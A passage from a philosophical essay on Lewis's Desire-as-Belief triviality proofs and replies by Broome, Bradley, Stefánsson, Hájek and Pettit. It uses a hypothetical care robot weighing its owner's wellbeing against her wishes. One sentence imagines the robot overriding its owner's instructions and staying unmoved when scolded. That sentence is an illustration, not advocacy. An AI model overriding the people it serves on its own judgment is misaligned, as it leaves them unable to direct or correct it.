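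Imaging can lead to terrible choices. Suppose the devil offers you a game in which you flip a fair coin a huge number of times. If every flip lands heads, you go to hell. Otherwise you get two sweets, and if you refuse to play you get one. On some theories of counterfactuals, including one Williams has defended, it is true of someone who doesn't play that if she had played, the coin wouldn't have landed heads every time. Under imaging, hell therefore gets no weight, and you should play for the extra sweet. On the chance version, you multiply the tiny chance of hell by how bad hell is, and you refuse. Williams also mentions cases from John Hawthorne in which someone can be certain that B would happen if A did, although the chance of B given A is only one in three.

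A defender of imaging could blame the theories of counterfactuals. Williams thinks this only moves the problem. If credences in counterfactuals have to match expected chances, the impossibility proof applies again. If they don't, we should expect more cases like the devil's game. However, Listwa (2018) argues in *The faulty signal problem* that a genuinely causal decision theory requires imaging, and that Lewis's own version, which relies on conditionalization, still treats the agent as someone producing evidence. If Listwa is right, the argument from causal hypotheses is weaker, because it depends on the sort of theory he rejects. The causal escape from Lewis's proof remains available, but anyone who uses it has to address the devil's game.

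### Whether learning A changes the desirability of A

Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, rejects Invariance even for evidential desirability. He and Bradley repeat the argument in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*. Invariance follows from Jeffrey's formula together with fixed values for complete worlds, as shown above. But their argument comes from another part of Jeffrey's theory, his treatment of tautologies, which are propositions that can't be false. A tautology such as "Either she has taken her tablets or she hasn't" is never news, so Jeffrey set its desirability at zero.

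Let B be the proposition that the robot's owner has already taken her tablets. Jeffrey's formula makes the desirability of the tautology "B or not-B" the average of V(B) and V(not-B), weighted by the robot's credences. If that average must always be zero, V(B) has to fall as the robot becomes more confident of B:

| Credence in B | V(B) | V(not-B) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | -1 | 0 |
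| 0.9 | 0.5 | -4.5 | 0 |

When the robot doubts that she has taken them, hearing that she has is very good news. When it is nearly sure, the same news is only slightly good, and hearing that she hasn't would be very bad news. V(B) is zero once the robot is certain of B, whereas Invariance would require it to stay at 4.

Bradley and Stefánsson think this is how desire ought to work. You aren't thrilled to learn that you will survive the day, because you expected to, but you would be devastated to learn that you won't. They quote Socrates in Plato's *Symposium*, who says that everyone who desires something desires what he doesn't already have. They also appeal to economists' practice of measuring a desire by what someone would give up to satisfy it. Nobody would give up much to make something true that she already knows is true.

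But the gap between V(B) and V(not-B) is 5 in both rows of the table. The change in credence moves the zero point but doesn't change how much better the robot rates her having taken the tablets than her not having taken them. On the original scale, B is worth 4 and not-B is worth -1, so at a credence of 0.9 the tautology would be worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (-1) = 3.5. Subtracting 3.5 from every value brings the tautology back to zero and gives exactly the second row.

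Schwarz generalizes this point. After an agent learns something, we can keep the values of complete worlds fixed or keep the value of the tautology at zero, but usually not both. If we keep the worlds fixed, the desirability of A after learning B is V(A ∧ B), and Invariance holds. If we keep the tautology at zero, it is V(A ∧ B) − V(B), and Invariance fails. Schwarz finds both formulas natural in some way. Suppose two independent prizes are worth $5 each to you. The second formula gives $5, which is what you should pay for one prize if you already have the other. The first gives $10, which reflects how happy you would be to learn that you had both. He compares arguing about which formula is correct to arguing about whether temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and credits the main idea to a 1977 paper by Jeffrey.

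Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the desirabilities assigned to worlds can change without changing the ordering of those worlds from better to worse. They use this to reassure people who believe in objective goodness and dislike the idea that a thing's goodness could depend on how likely it is. On their view, desirabilities only represent that ordering, just as degrees represent which things are warmer than others.

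Desire-as-Belief, however, restricts the scale, because it equates desirabilities with credences, which run from 0 to 1. Suppose we set the tautology's desirability at some constant t between 0 and 1, and the robot learns that the daughter phoned and that this was good. It is now certain of Å, so by Desire-as-Belief the desirability of the call must be 1. But it is also certain that she phoned, so the call is no more news than a tautology, and its desirability must be t. If the robot had instead learned that she phoned and that this was *not* good, the call's desirability would have to be both 0 and t. No constant t can equal both 1 and 0. Moving the zero therefore blocks Lewis's proof but allows a shorter one. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this result by letting the content of the goodness propositions change as the agent learns, which gives up the fixed Å that Lewis was testing.

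### Lewis's argument for Invariance

Lewis defended Invariance by saying that a complete world already includes the facts about what is good in it. He imagined a case in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer excruciating pain forever. He said he had to call this case good. His actual opinion that pain is no good led him to give the case almost no credence, but it didn't change how he valued the case, because the case includes its own hypothesis about what is good.

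Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this requires very strange propositions. A world that leaves open nothing that could affect its value must settle whether the daughter's phoning is good, whether it is good that her phoning is good, and so on, up to whether the whole world is good. There would have to be a proposition of the form "she phones, and that is good, and …, and it is good that this very proposition is true". They see no reason why an anti-Humean should believe in such self-evaluating propositions. Someone can think rain tomorrow would be good without having a view on whether it would be good for that to be good.

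In Bradley and List's framework, a world is a pair consisting of a factual state, which covers all the physical facts, and an evaluative state, which covers the facts about what is good. The proposition that something purely factual is good is purely evaluative, and the framework has no propositions about whether evaluative propositions are themselves good. For example, it includes the proposition that a daughter's call is good, but not the proposition that the call's being good is good.

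Bradley and List then consider agents whose credence in each pair is the credence in the factual state multiplied by the credence in the evaluative state. The robot waiting in the hall started out like this. Its credence that the daughter phones and that this is good was 0.3, which is 0.5 × 0.6, and the other three cells of its table work the same way. They prove that Desire-as-Belief and Invariance can both hold for such agents, and continue to hold as long as the agents learn only factual propositions. The nurse's note is not a factual proposition, because "A or Å" has implications for both facts and values.

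One might object that facts about value depend on the other facts, so we can't combine factual and evaluative states freely. Bradley and List answer that an agent who doesn't know the correct moral theory can still treat many combinations as possible. That seems right. The bigger problem is that if an agent's credences about facts and its credences about values are completely independent, no fact can ever be evidence about value, so the agent can't be a value learner. If a robot with such credences overrode its owner's instructions and she scolded it, it would remain exactly as confident as before that wellbeing matters more than her stated wishes.

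The consistency result also covers less than it might seem to. Suppose that if the daughter phones, she is equally likely to be kind or sharp, and that a kind call has a desirability of 0.9 and a sharp one 0.3. Her phoning then has a desirability of 0.6. If the robot learns that she has had a bad day, and now thinks a sharp call is three times as likely as a kind one, Jeffrey's formula lowers the desirability of her phoning to 0.45. But her bad day is a plain fact, so learning about it can't change the robot's credence in a purely evaluative proposition, and its credence that her phoning is good stays at 0.6. Bradley and List seem aware of this sort of difficulty. They say in a footnote that the least objectionable form of Desire-as-Belief applies only to factual states specified in full detail, and that desire and credence may differ for other propositions.

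For agents who do see connections between what happens and what is good, Bradley and List would give up Invariance, which they think such connections make implausible. In their example, we are poor sprinters but good high-jumpers, and we don't know how much each event counts towards being a good athlete. We will prefer worlds where jumping counts for more. If we then learn that we are going to sprint well, we may prefer worlds where sprinting counts for more, so our evaluations of worlds seem to depend on our beliefs about the facts.

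I don't think this example touches Lewis's assumption, 

because a complete world already includes how well we sprint and jump. Suppose a world is worth 1 if the event we do well in is the one that counts, and 0 if it isn't. If we are 80% sure that we will do well at jumping rather than sprinting, then "jumping is what counts" has a desirability of 0.8. If we learn that we will do well at sprinting instead, it drops to 0. None of the complete worlds has changed in value. This is the same kind of change as when the robot learned of its owner's foul mood and stopped wanting to remind her.

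### Agents with fixed utilities

In most designs for artificial agents, the designer fixes the scale in advance by assigning a number to each complete outcome, and nothing the agent learns changes those numbers or moves their zero. The critics of Invariance don't discuss such agents, so what follows is an inference from Schwarz's general point, not a result from the literature.

Suppose the robot's worlds are pairs of the kind Bradley and List describe, and its designer has stored a number u(w) for each pair. This number measures how good the factual half is by the standards of the evaluative half. It doesn't depend on the robot's credences, and no proposition has to evaluate itself. The desirability of A is then Σ P(w | A) · u(w). As we saw, learning A leaves the credences given A unchanged. The stored numbers don't change either, so the desirability of A stays the same.

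Invariance therefore holds exactly for this robot, and Lewis's proof applies to it. After the nurse's note, the robot is 75% confident that a reminder would be good but still desires one to degree 0.6. The designer could add a screen that displays desirabilities shifted so that the tautology's is zero. This would subtract the same amount from every option, so the robot would make the same choices. An agent can thus satisfy Invariance without self-evaluating propositions, though Bradley and Stefánsson may well be right that Lewis's own argument for Invariance needs them.

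### What an agent can learn on its own

Williams would rather resist the assumption that an agent can learn any proposition without learning anything else. For example, learning that the daughter phoned might always change some opinion about what is good.

An anti-Humean may think that moving us to act is part of what makes something a judgement about goodness. On that view, a state in which an agent's desires don't match its beliefs about goodness is incoherent, so a rule that produces such a state can't be a rational way to learn. Williams also reports Andrew McGonigal's suggestion that an agent in this state is perfectly rational but has a thinner concept of goodness. It may use the same word "good", and even refer to the same thing, without having the concept that moves people.

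This objection blocks Lewis's argument as he wrote it, but a small change to the proof, which isn't in Williams's paper, avoids much of the objection. Suppose that utilities are fixed, that Jeffrey's formula holds, and that the robot can never learn only that the daughter phoned. If she phones, it will learn either that she phoned and sounded relieved (E₁) or that she phoned and sounded cross (E₂), together with whatever information about value comes with it.

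1. V(A) is the average of V(E₁) and V(E₂), weighted by the robot's credence in each given A.
2. After the robot learns E₁, the desirability of A is V(E₁). By Desire-as-Belief, this must equal its new credence in Å, which is P(Å | E₁). The same goes for E₂.
3. So V(A) is the weighted average of P(Å | E₁) and P(Å | E₂), which is P(Å | A).

If the two kinds of call are equally likely, and the robot would be 80% confident that phoning was good after a relieved call and 40% confident after a cross one, then V(A) and P(Å | A) must both be 0.6. By Desire-as-Belief, P(Å) is also 0.6. P(Å) therefore equals P(Å | A), which is the independence claim, and the derivation never requires the robot to learn only A.

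A defender can still avoid outright contradiction by accepting the implausible independence claim and ruling out evidence, like the nurse's note, that would undermine it. Williams recognizes that the doubt about learning is only a start. He says the more interesting challenge is to explain how an agent *should* update when it seems to receive plain factual information.

### Whether Lewis tested the right equation

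Ruth Weintraub argued in 2007 that no sensible anti-Humean would accept Lewis's equation, and Daskal developed her objection in 2010. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* finds in both, at least indirectly, the worry that beliefs about how good something is shouldn't depend on how likely it is. News value does depend on likelihood. As the robot became surer that its owner had taken her tablets, V(B) fell from 4 to 0.5, but her having taken them was no less good. News value therefore seems to be the wrong quantity for an anti-Humean to equate with belief in goodness.

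Daskal proposed that beliefs about the good should instead match "absolute value", presumably meaning value not measured against what the agent already expects. He argued that arguments like Lewis's don't work against this version. But changing the scale can't be enough on its own, because Lewis's proof applies to the robot with fixed utilities, which doesn't measure value against its expectations either.

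Byrne and Hájek suggest more generally that decision theory may be unable to express anti-Humeanism. Williams thinks this would be bad for everyone, because anti-Humeans couldn't explain their view to decision theorists, and decision theorists couldn't study how people choose if anti-Humeanism is true. Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the refutation may apply only to hyper-idealized agents. That may help someone whose theory is about human beings, but it helps a designer less, because the problem in the nurse's note example arises for a robot that needs only to do arithmetic on a four-cell table.

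Campbell makes the boldest claim, that the proof is unsound by Lewis's own principles. He accepts Invariance but argues that Lewis misunderstood what kind of thing Å is.

1. It is trivially true that it would be good for H to be true, and trivially false that it would be good for H to be false. By Desire-as-Belief, V(H) = 1 and V(not-H) = 0.
2. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of a tautology is V(H) · P(H) + V(not-H) · P(not-H), which is just P(H).
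3. By the same formula, it is also V(A) · P(A) + V(not-A) · P(not-A). So this sum equals P(H).
4. Now let the agent learn A. The credence in A becomes 1 and the credence in not-A becomes 0. Given Invariance, it follows that V(A) = P(H | A).
5. By Desire-as-Belief, V(A) = P(Å). So P(Å) = P(H | A).

Campbell concludes that a credence in Å is really a credence conditional on A. Lewis's table treated A and Å as logically independent propositions, which could overlap in any proportion. If Campbell is right, that treatment begs the question, because credence in Å already assumes A. Learning A then couldn't change that credence, so the independence claim would hold whatever the evidence.

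The derivation is valid, but it seems to help Lewis more than it hurts him. Suppose Å is a proposition, and the robot learns "A or Å". As with the nurse's note, its credence in Å goes up, but its credence in H given A doesn't change. So P(Å) and P(H | A) are no longer equal, and Campbell has shown that Desire-as-Belief requires them to be. Redrawing the table doesn't prevent this difference, since it follows from the probability axioms for any two propositions.

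Campbell anticipates a reply like this and concedes that Lewis could appeal to his own 1976 result about conditionals, which implies that no fixed proposition could have a credence that always equals P(H | A). Campbell answers that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave, and that the 1976 result is controversial. One could deny that Å is an ordinary proposition, as some philosophers do for conditionals. But then P(Å) is no longer a credence that something is true, and only V(A) = P(H | A) remains of Desire-as-Belief. Lewis never tried to refute that formula, which looks just like Desire by Necessity except that Campbell lets H differ from one agent to another.

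## Desire as expected goodness

In one example, two of your friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and will both drown if nobody helps them. You are 90% sure that saving Ann would be good, and just as sure about saving Bob. You find saving both about twice as desirable as saving only one. By Desire-as-Belief, saving Ann has a desirability of 0.9 for you, so saving both should have a desirability of about 1.8. You would then have to be about 180% sure that saving both is good, which is impossible.

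*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* uses this case against every version of Desire-as-Belief on which a thing is simply good or not good. Nobody in the boat learns anything, so the argument doesn't depend on Invariance or conditionalization. Measuring desire causally doesn't avoid the problem, because the consequences of rescuing two friends are also about twice as valuable as those of rescuing one.

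A defender could say that you should be less sure that saving Ann is good. But your credence would then have to be at most 0.5, no higher than your credence that a fair coin will land heads. With six friends in the water, it could be at most one in six. Or the defender could say that saving both friends is only slightly more desirable than saving one. If you were 95% sure that saving both is good, saving Bob as well would add only 0.05 to the 0.9 for saving Ann. Yet once Ann was safe, you would surely still risk a great deal to save Bob.

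A better reply is that "twice as desirable" means nothing, because on the orthodox view Schwarz describes, the zero and unit of desirability are conventions. But Desire-as-Belief fixes both, since it assigns 0 to what is certainly not good and 1 to what is certainly good. Suppose losing both friends is certainly not good. Then saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann if you are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and a fifty-fifty chance of saving both or neither. It is hard to see why rationality would forbid that indifference.

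So goodness has to come in degrees. But degrees alone don't rescue Desire-as-Belief, because the nurse can rewrite her note to say that either A is true or A is better than the robot expected. It also matters what the degrees measure.

### Averaging over worlds

Broome's proposal in 1991 was to grade complete possible worlds. Let Gᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree i, so that exactly one of these propositions is true. *Desire-as-Expectation* is the thesis that for any rational agent

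V(A) = Σᵢ i · P(Gᵢ | A)

You should desire A to the degree that you would expect the world to be good if you learned that A was true.

Treating desire as expected goodness handles the case of the drowning friends. Suppose the world in which both drown is at level 0, and you are 90% sure that each rescue makes the world one unit better and 10% sure that rescues make no difference. Saving only Ann then has a desirability of 0.9, and saving both has a desirability of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. This is possible because an average level of goodness, unlike a credence, can exceed 1.

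The robot in the hall, which doesn't know whether its owner's daughter will phone about the tablets, again provides an example, this time a fuller one. Suppose only the evening's goodness is in doubt, and it can be 0, 5 or 10. The robot is 60% sure that its owner's wellbeing matters more than her stated wishes. If her wellbeing matters more, the evening is a 10 when the owner takes her tablets and a 0 when she doesn't. If her wishes matter more, the evening is a 10 when her daughter doesn't phone and a 5 when she does. The robot thinks its owner is 80% likely to take the tablets after a call and 40% likely without one, and it doesn't treat a call as evidence about what matters.

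| | Level 0 | Level 5 | Level 10 | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given that the daughter phones | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| Given that she doesn't | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 | 6.4 |

The 0.48, for instance, comes from multiplying the 60% credence that wellbeing matters more by the 80% chance of the tablets. The robot slightly prefers that the daughter should phone.

Suppose the owner scolds the robot for something it did earlier, and its credence that wellbeing matters more falls to about 0.43, as in the earlier scolding example. The robot has learned nothing new about the tablets or the daughter, but the desirability of a call falls to about 6.3 and that of no call rises to about 7.4, so it now prefers that she not phone. Its desire has changed because its opinion about what matters has changed, while the value of each complete world has stayed the same. The example makes the strong assumption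 that a 10 for wellbeing and a 10 for respected wishes are the same amount of goodness.

### The derivation, and what it takes for granted

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* presents Broome's thesis as nothing more than Jeffrey's formula rewritten. The derivation is short.

1. Exactly one of the Gᵢ is true, so by Jeffrey's formula V(A) = Σᵢ P(Gᵢ | A) · V(A ∧ Gᵢ).
2. V(A ∧ Gᵢ) is an average of the values of the worlds in which A and Gᵢ are both true. Each of those worlds has the value i, so the average is also i.
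3. Therefore V(A) = Σᵢ i · P(Gᵢ | A).

The two sides of the equation are the same sum. Jeffrey's formula adds up the worlds' values, weighted by credence, one world at a time, while Broome's first groups worlds of equal value. If the robot learns E, both sides replace credences given A with credences given both A and E, so the equation still holds as long as the worlds keep their values. It also holds under the less definite changes of credence in Lewis's 1988 proof, because both sides now change in the same way.

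The nurse's note is no longer a problem, because it changed the credence in Å, which isn't in Broome's formula, and left every credence given A unchanged. We can also write a new note about the goodness of the world: "Either her daughter phones tonight, or the evening will be a 10." If the robot thought a call was as likely as not, this note raises its credence that the evening will be a 10 from 0.56 to about 0.68. The desirability of no call rises from 6.4 to 10, while the desirability of a call stays at 6.8, as it should, since the note gives no information about what the evening will be like if she phones.

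Causal decision theorists can also adopt a version of Desire-as-Expectation. If we replace P(Gᵢ | A) with the agent's credence in Gᵢ on the counterfactual supposition that A, the same regrouping of worlds turns the causal formula into an average of goodness levels. This works whichever account of counterfactual supposition is right, so an anti-Humean who adopts Desire-as-Expectation doesn't have to take a side in the debate about imaging and the devil's coins.

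Step 2 needs the most scrutiny because it treats the value the agent gives a world as equal to the world's goodness. If Gᵢ just means "the worlds this agent values at i", that is true by definition, but then Broome's thesis is true of every agent who obeys Jeffrey's formula, including one who wants only other people's misery. If Gᵢ is about how good the worlds really are, the thesis is a much stronger claim, and step 2 assumes the part that an anti-Humean would most like to prove.

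Suppose a designer builds a second robot with the same credences as the first, but has it value each world at 10 minus the world's goodness. It gives a call a desirability of 3.2 and no call a desirability of 3.6, so it hopes for no call, whereas the first robot hoped for a call before the scolding. The second robot obeys Jeffrey's formula, learns by conditionalization and knows as much about goodness as the first. It is irrational only if rationality requires agents to value worlds according to their goodness, and decision theory doesn't include that requirement.

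### Lewis's surviving equation

Lewis's proof left one equation standing, V(A) = P(Å | A), which he took to be Desire by Necessity in disguise. That thesis is Desire-as-Expectation with only two levels. Suppose every world is either good, at level 1, or not good, at level 0, and let G be the fixed proposition that the world is good. Broome's sum then has only one term that isn't zero:

V(A) = 1 · P(G | A) + 0 · P(not-G | A) = P(G | A)

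To get back to P(Å | A), we need "A is good" and "the world is good" to have the same credence given A. They will if we take "it would be good for the daughter to phone" to mean that if she phones, the world is good. The two propositions then have the same truth value in every world where she phones. They can differ in worlds where she doesn't phone, since a call might have been good although things went badly without one, but those worlds don't affect credences given A.

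*A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* treats Lewis's thesis and Broome's as the same, but the number of levels of goodness matters. If there were only two levels, someone who knew all the facts and was certain what was good would have to value every outcome at exactly 0 or 1. They couldn't find saving both friends twice as desirable as saving one, unless they valued each outcome at 0.

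### What is left to dispute

Broome thought anti-Humeans could claim that some desires result from beliefs alone without identifying desires with beliefs or equating their strengths. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* quotes his version of the claim, that sometimes "no desire, other than desires which result from beliefs alone, need enter into" what we do. Desire-as-Expectation suits this claim because, once the worlds are graded, the agent's credences fix the desirability of everything else.

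Broome thought that Humeans could accept the formula too. Both sides can agree that you should desire a thing as much as you expect good from it, and still disagree about what ultimately makes a world good. On his account, Humeans think it must be people's desires, and anti-Humeans deny this. Both might think a world in which the owner swallows her tablets and sleeps well is better than one in which she doesn't. The Humean thinks it is better because she, or somebody, wants her to be well, while the anti-Humean thinks it could be better even if nobody cared. They can still agree on every number in the robot's table.

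A subjectivist can also accept the formula by reading Gᵢ as "my desires are satisfied to degree i". On that reading, you should want things to the degree that you expect them to satisfy you. As we saw, many subjectivists would have to give up this link if it took the form of Desire-as-Belief, but they can keep it in Broome's form.

However, Broome has changed what the dispute is about. The Humean view we started with was about what motivates people, and it leaves open what makes things good. A philosopher can hold that suffering is bad whatever anyone wants, but that nobody acts to relieve it without some desire to do so. Broome classifies this philosopher as an anti-Humean, though Lewis would have counted them as an ally. The philosopher can say that the two robots believe the same truths about goodness, but only the first has a standing desire for good worlds. An anti-Humean about motivation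 has to say that the second robot is irrational, or that it doesn't really have beliefs about goodness. Broome's formula is compatible with all of these answers.

### Why the link runs through whole worlds

It would be natural to take one more step. P(Gᵢ | A) is the credence that the world is good to degree i given A, and that sounds very much like the credence that *A is good to degree i*. If we write Åᵢ for that ordinary proposition about A, the step is to assume that

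P(Åᵢ) = P(Gᵢ | A)

for every rational agent. Desirability would then be an average over plain beliefs about A, and we would have something close to Desire-as-Belief with degrees added. According to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Broome insisted that we resist this step because of Lewis's 1976 result about conditionals, whose reasoning works just as well for propositions about goodness.

Let A again be the proposition that the daughter phones, and take level 10.

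1. If the robot learned that the evening was not a 10, its credence in G₁₀ given A would be 0. So its credence in Å₁₀ would have to be 0.
2. If it learned that the evening was a 10, its credence in G₁₀ given A would be 1. So its credence in Å₁₀ would have to be 1.
3. Its present credence in Å₁₀ is the average of these, weighted by its credence in each thing it might learn. That is 1 · P(G₁₀) + 0 · P(not-G₁₀), or just P(G₁₀).
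4. So P(G₁₀ | A) = P(G₁₀).

In the robot's case, the first was 0.48 and the second, before the new note, was 0.56. The same argument works at every other level that is possible both with a call and without one. If it applied to all levels and every proposition, nothing could be better or worse news than anything else, so the agent would be indifferent to everything.

Line 1 is a problem even without the other lines. If the evening isn't a 10, that may be because the daughter didn't phone, so the robot shouldn't conclude that a call wouldn't have made it a 10. Russell and Hawthorne base their short version of Lewis's proof on this step and illustrate it with Andrew, who may or may not be at a talk. When you learn that Andrew is happy if he is there, you usually still don't know whether he is happy. But if your credence in the conditional had to match your conditional credence, the conditional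 would imply that he is.

One could reply that "A is good to degree 10" can't be true or false, as many philosophers have said of conditionals. That isn't enough, because the proof doesn't use the concept of truth. Lewis recognized this and suggested that a defender might also forbid joining conditionals to other claims with "and", or restrict the rule for adding probabilities. Russell and Hawthorne argue that their short version of the proof uses neither step. Williams's doubt about learning applies here too, since someone could deny that an agent can ever learn only that the evening is not a 10.

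This leaves anti-Humeans with a consistent link, but perhaps not the one they had in mind. Williams grants that Broome's version gives them what they need if only judgements about complete outcomes have to motivate, but he thinks it natural to want more. His example is the belief that giving this money to charity is good, which we would expect to move someone to give. Broome's formula contains no belief with that content, only credences about how good the whole world is, given that you give. Thinking that giving is good would mean assigning more credence to the higher levels of goodness if you give than if you don't.

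I doubt that the loss is as great as it sounds. The robot's belief that wellbeing matters more is an ordinary belief about value, and it affected what the robot wanted, since the desirability of a call is 5 + 3 · P(W | A), where W is the proposition that wellbeing matters more. Similarly, coming to believe that a charity does what it claims, or that distant strangers matter as much as neighbours, can make you want to give. But no such belief can fix the strength of the desire in every agent who has it. The philosopher who voted for Meane could say that his beliefs about philosophy and fairness made him expect a better world if the department hired her, but he couldn't claim that every rational voter's desire must match their credence in one fixed proposition, "hiring Meane would be good".

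Russell and Hawthorne consider a weaker link between desires and ordinary beliefs, the principle that if you learn that the value of A is x, you should then desire A to degree x. This principle doesn't equate desires with credences, but it implies that if one box is worth ten dollars and another is worth twenty, you can't get both boxes.

To see why, suppose an agent doesn't know whether A is true, but knows exactly which world is actual if it is. That agent desires A as much as it values that world. So if A is true and has value x, the *whole world* must have value x, and a world in which you get both boxes would have to be worth ten and twenty at once. Restricting the principle to agents who don't yet know whether A is true doesn't help, because this agent doesn't know. "Giving to this charity is good to degree 7" would have to settle, once you had given, how good everything is, including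 events on the other side of the world. Nobody who praises a charity means that, but Gᵢ is a claim about how good the whole world is, and there is nothing strange about saying that the world can't be good to two different degrees.

### Nissan-Rozen's result and the need for degrees

*A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) combines Desire-as-Expectation with three further conditions. Desire-as-Expectation does not lead to triviality by itself. The robot in the hall satisfies it, obeys Jeffrey's formula, learns by conditionalization and keeps the values of worlds fixed. Its state of mind is not trivial, since it is unsure what will happen and what matters, and still prefers some things to others. At least one of the three conditions must therefore require something more. A defender can keep everything the robot does and reject the extra requirement, though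 this is a weakness in the defence if the requirement is as reasonable as Nissan-Rozen thinks.

His earlier work raises a more basic doubt, about the numbers attached to the levels. In *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)*, Nissan-Rozen (2011) asks how people should choose when they find that their moral judgements are inconsistent. Someone might judge a better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. These judgements don't put a, b and c in order, so we can't use them to decide which worlds belong at which level. Nissan-Rozen concludes that a theory of choice for such people should use only their degrees of belief in comparisons, such as "this act is morally better than that one", not degrees of moral value.

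Comparisons of value also raise problems. Nissan-Rozen tried to build a theory of them and reached what he calls a problematic result. He concludes that it is very difficult, if not impossible, to reason one's way to a moral theory that covers every possible choice. Russell and Hawthorne show that even a modest principle about comparisons fails. The principle is that learning that A is better than B should always make you desire A more than B. If you already know that you will get a million dollars and have a pleasant lunch, neither is news, so you desire them equally. The principle would then imply that the money can't be better than the lunch if you are going to get both. Comparing getting only the money with getting only the lunch would avoid this, because the two can't both happen.

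Broome's formula, at least, needs degrees of goodness. Suppose that for the robot before the scolding, an evening when the daughter phones against her mother's wishes is a 2 instead of a 5. The three kinds of evening keep the same order, and the robot is as confident as before about which it will get. But the desirability of a call drops from 6.8 to 5.6, while that of no call stays at 6.4, so the robot now hopes she won't phone.

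## Goodness that depends on the agent's own attitudes

Broome avoids Lewis's proof by replacing the proposition that A is good with propositions about the whole world. Hájek and Pettit keep Lewis's equation and a belief about A itself, but they let the content of "A is good" depend on who is thinking it and in what state of mind. This makes "A is good" *indexical*, like "I am hungry", which is about you when you say it and about your neighbour when she says it.

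Lewis's thesis requires a single goodness proposition for A, written Å, to serve every rational state of mind. Hájek and Pettit propose a thesis they call *Indexical Desire-as-Belief*, in which the proposition can vary with the state of mind. It says that for every rational state of mind, there is a goodness proposition for A such that the desirability of A equals the credence in that proposition. Lewis's proofs compare the agent's credence in Å before and after the agent learns something, so they work only if Å is the same proposition both times.

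### Moving the boundary

After the robot in the hall read the nurse's note, it was 75% confident that a reminder from the daughter would be good, but it desired one only to degree 0.6. If "a reminder would be good" now expresses a different proposition, the equation requires only that the robot have a credence of 0.6 in that proposition.

The note left three cells of the robot's table, with credences of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, and no combination of these adds up to 0.6. Hájek and Pettit point out in a footnote that if an agent has only finitely many different credences, some of its degrees of desire may match none of them. So the robot needs finer distinctions. Suppose it also considers whether the daughter, if she doesn't phone, is at home or at work.

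| After the note | Credence | Old "a reminder would be good" | New "a reminder would be good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She phones, and that is good | 0.375 | True | True |
| She phones, and that is not good | 0.25 | False | False |
| She doesn't phone, and is at home | 0.225 | True | True |
| She doesn't phone, and is at work | 0.15 | True | False |
| Total credence where true | | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The robot is still 75% sure of the old proposition, but it now means something different by "a reminder would be good". Its credence in the new proposition is 0.6, both unconditionally and given that the daughter phones. On a diagram, the boundary of "good" has moved to compensate for the change in credence.

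But a reminder is no worse on the evenings when the daughter works. The new proposition excludes those evenings only because their credence, 0.15, happens to equal the excess.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis anticipated this reply. He granted that if we may choose a new Å for each pair of credence and desirability functions, we can almost always find one that fits, but he thought no anti-Humean should celebrate "such an easy victory". Nothing about a proposition chosen this way would make us want to call it the proposition that A is *objectively* good. The example of the working evenings seems to support his view.

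Hájek and Pettit reply in Lewis's own words that "a trivial truth is still a truth". They add that the original question was whether beliefs are necessarily connected to desires, and that it did not involve objective goodness. Lewis suggested only later, in a footnote to the 1996 paper, that anti-Humeans really wanted an objective ethics.

That reply wouldn't help an anti-Humean much on its own. If the robot's desire for a reminder matches its credence in rain, no belief about value has produced the desire. But Hájek and Pettit point out that a goodness proposition can vary with the agent's state of mind without being chosen just to fit. A theory of value might supply a rule for what "good" means in each state of mind, and people might have independent reasons to accept the rule. They think such a theory could even be objectivist.

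### Theories with a rule of this kind

One candidate is *subjectivism*, as G. E. Moore described it a century ago. On this view, someone who calls a thing good is expressing the belief that she approves of it. "It is good that the daughter phoned" is about the attitudes of whoever says it, whether that is the daughter or her mother. James Dreier's *speaker-relativism*, from 1990, similarly holds that to call something good is to say that it meets the relevant standards, which may be the speaker's own.

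Expressivists hold that calling something good expresses approval. Hájek and Pettit argue that expressivists are also committed to an indexical view, because people who sincerely express approval must believe that they approve, which makes expressing approval hard to distinguish from saying that one approves. Many expressivists would resist this, since that distinction is supposed to separate them from subjectivists.

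The word "right" gives anti-Humeans another option. Consequentialists think that the right act is the one that best promotes the good, and many take this to be the act with the greatest expected goodness. If the expectations are the agent's own, then "reminding her is right" depends on the agent's credences, even if what is good is the same for everyone. Frank Jackson defended a view of this kind in 1991, and Peter Menzies and Graham Oddie opposed it in 1992. A consequentialist could also let the agent's own view of what is good determine what is right, but Hájek and Pettit find this less plausible, because most people think agents can be wrong about what is good.

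The option is also open to non-consequentialists. Someone might think people should keep their own promises, however that affects the number of promises others keep. That person can still ask people to keep only the promises they remember making, and what people remember depends on their state of mind.

All these views escape Lewis's proofs, but they don't necessarily satisfy his equation. A robot that can inspect its own desires may be certain that it approves of a reminder. On Moore's reading, its credence that a reminder is good is then 1, although it desires one only to degree 0.6. "Right" raises the same problem. When reminding the owner had a desirability of 0.69 and keeping quiet had 0.58, a robot that could calculate these values would be certain that reminding her was right and that keeping quiet wasn't, but it would desire the two almost equally. Hájek and Pettit don't argue for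 any of these theories, and claim only that the proofs don't rule them out. An anti-Humean who wants the equation to hold would have to explain why an agent's uncertainty about its own attitudes should match the strength of its desires.

Hájek and Pettit compare "right" with "rational". In decision theory's sense, you believe that an option is rational if and only if you believe that it maximizes your own expected utility. A link between that belief and your desires need not trouble a Humean. They suggest that Hume wanted to separate desires from beliefs about a world that doesn't depend on our desires, and that Lewis's results may support him on this. This concedes quite a lot to the Humean, because the belief that the anti-Humean links to desire is partly about the agent.

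### Whether people could still disagree

Suppose the owner says it was bad that her daughter phoned, and the daughter says it was good. If each is only reporting her own attitudes, they haven't contradicted each other, and both may be right. Similarly, a robot that called reminders good yesterday and calls them bad today wouldn't have retracted its earlier claim. Lewis had raised the same difficulty for Bas van Fraassen, who suggested in 1976 that the content of "if A, then B" might vary with the speaker's credences. Lewis asked how there could then be disagreements about a conditional, "or changes of mind".

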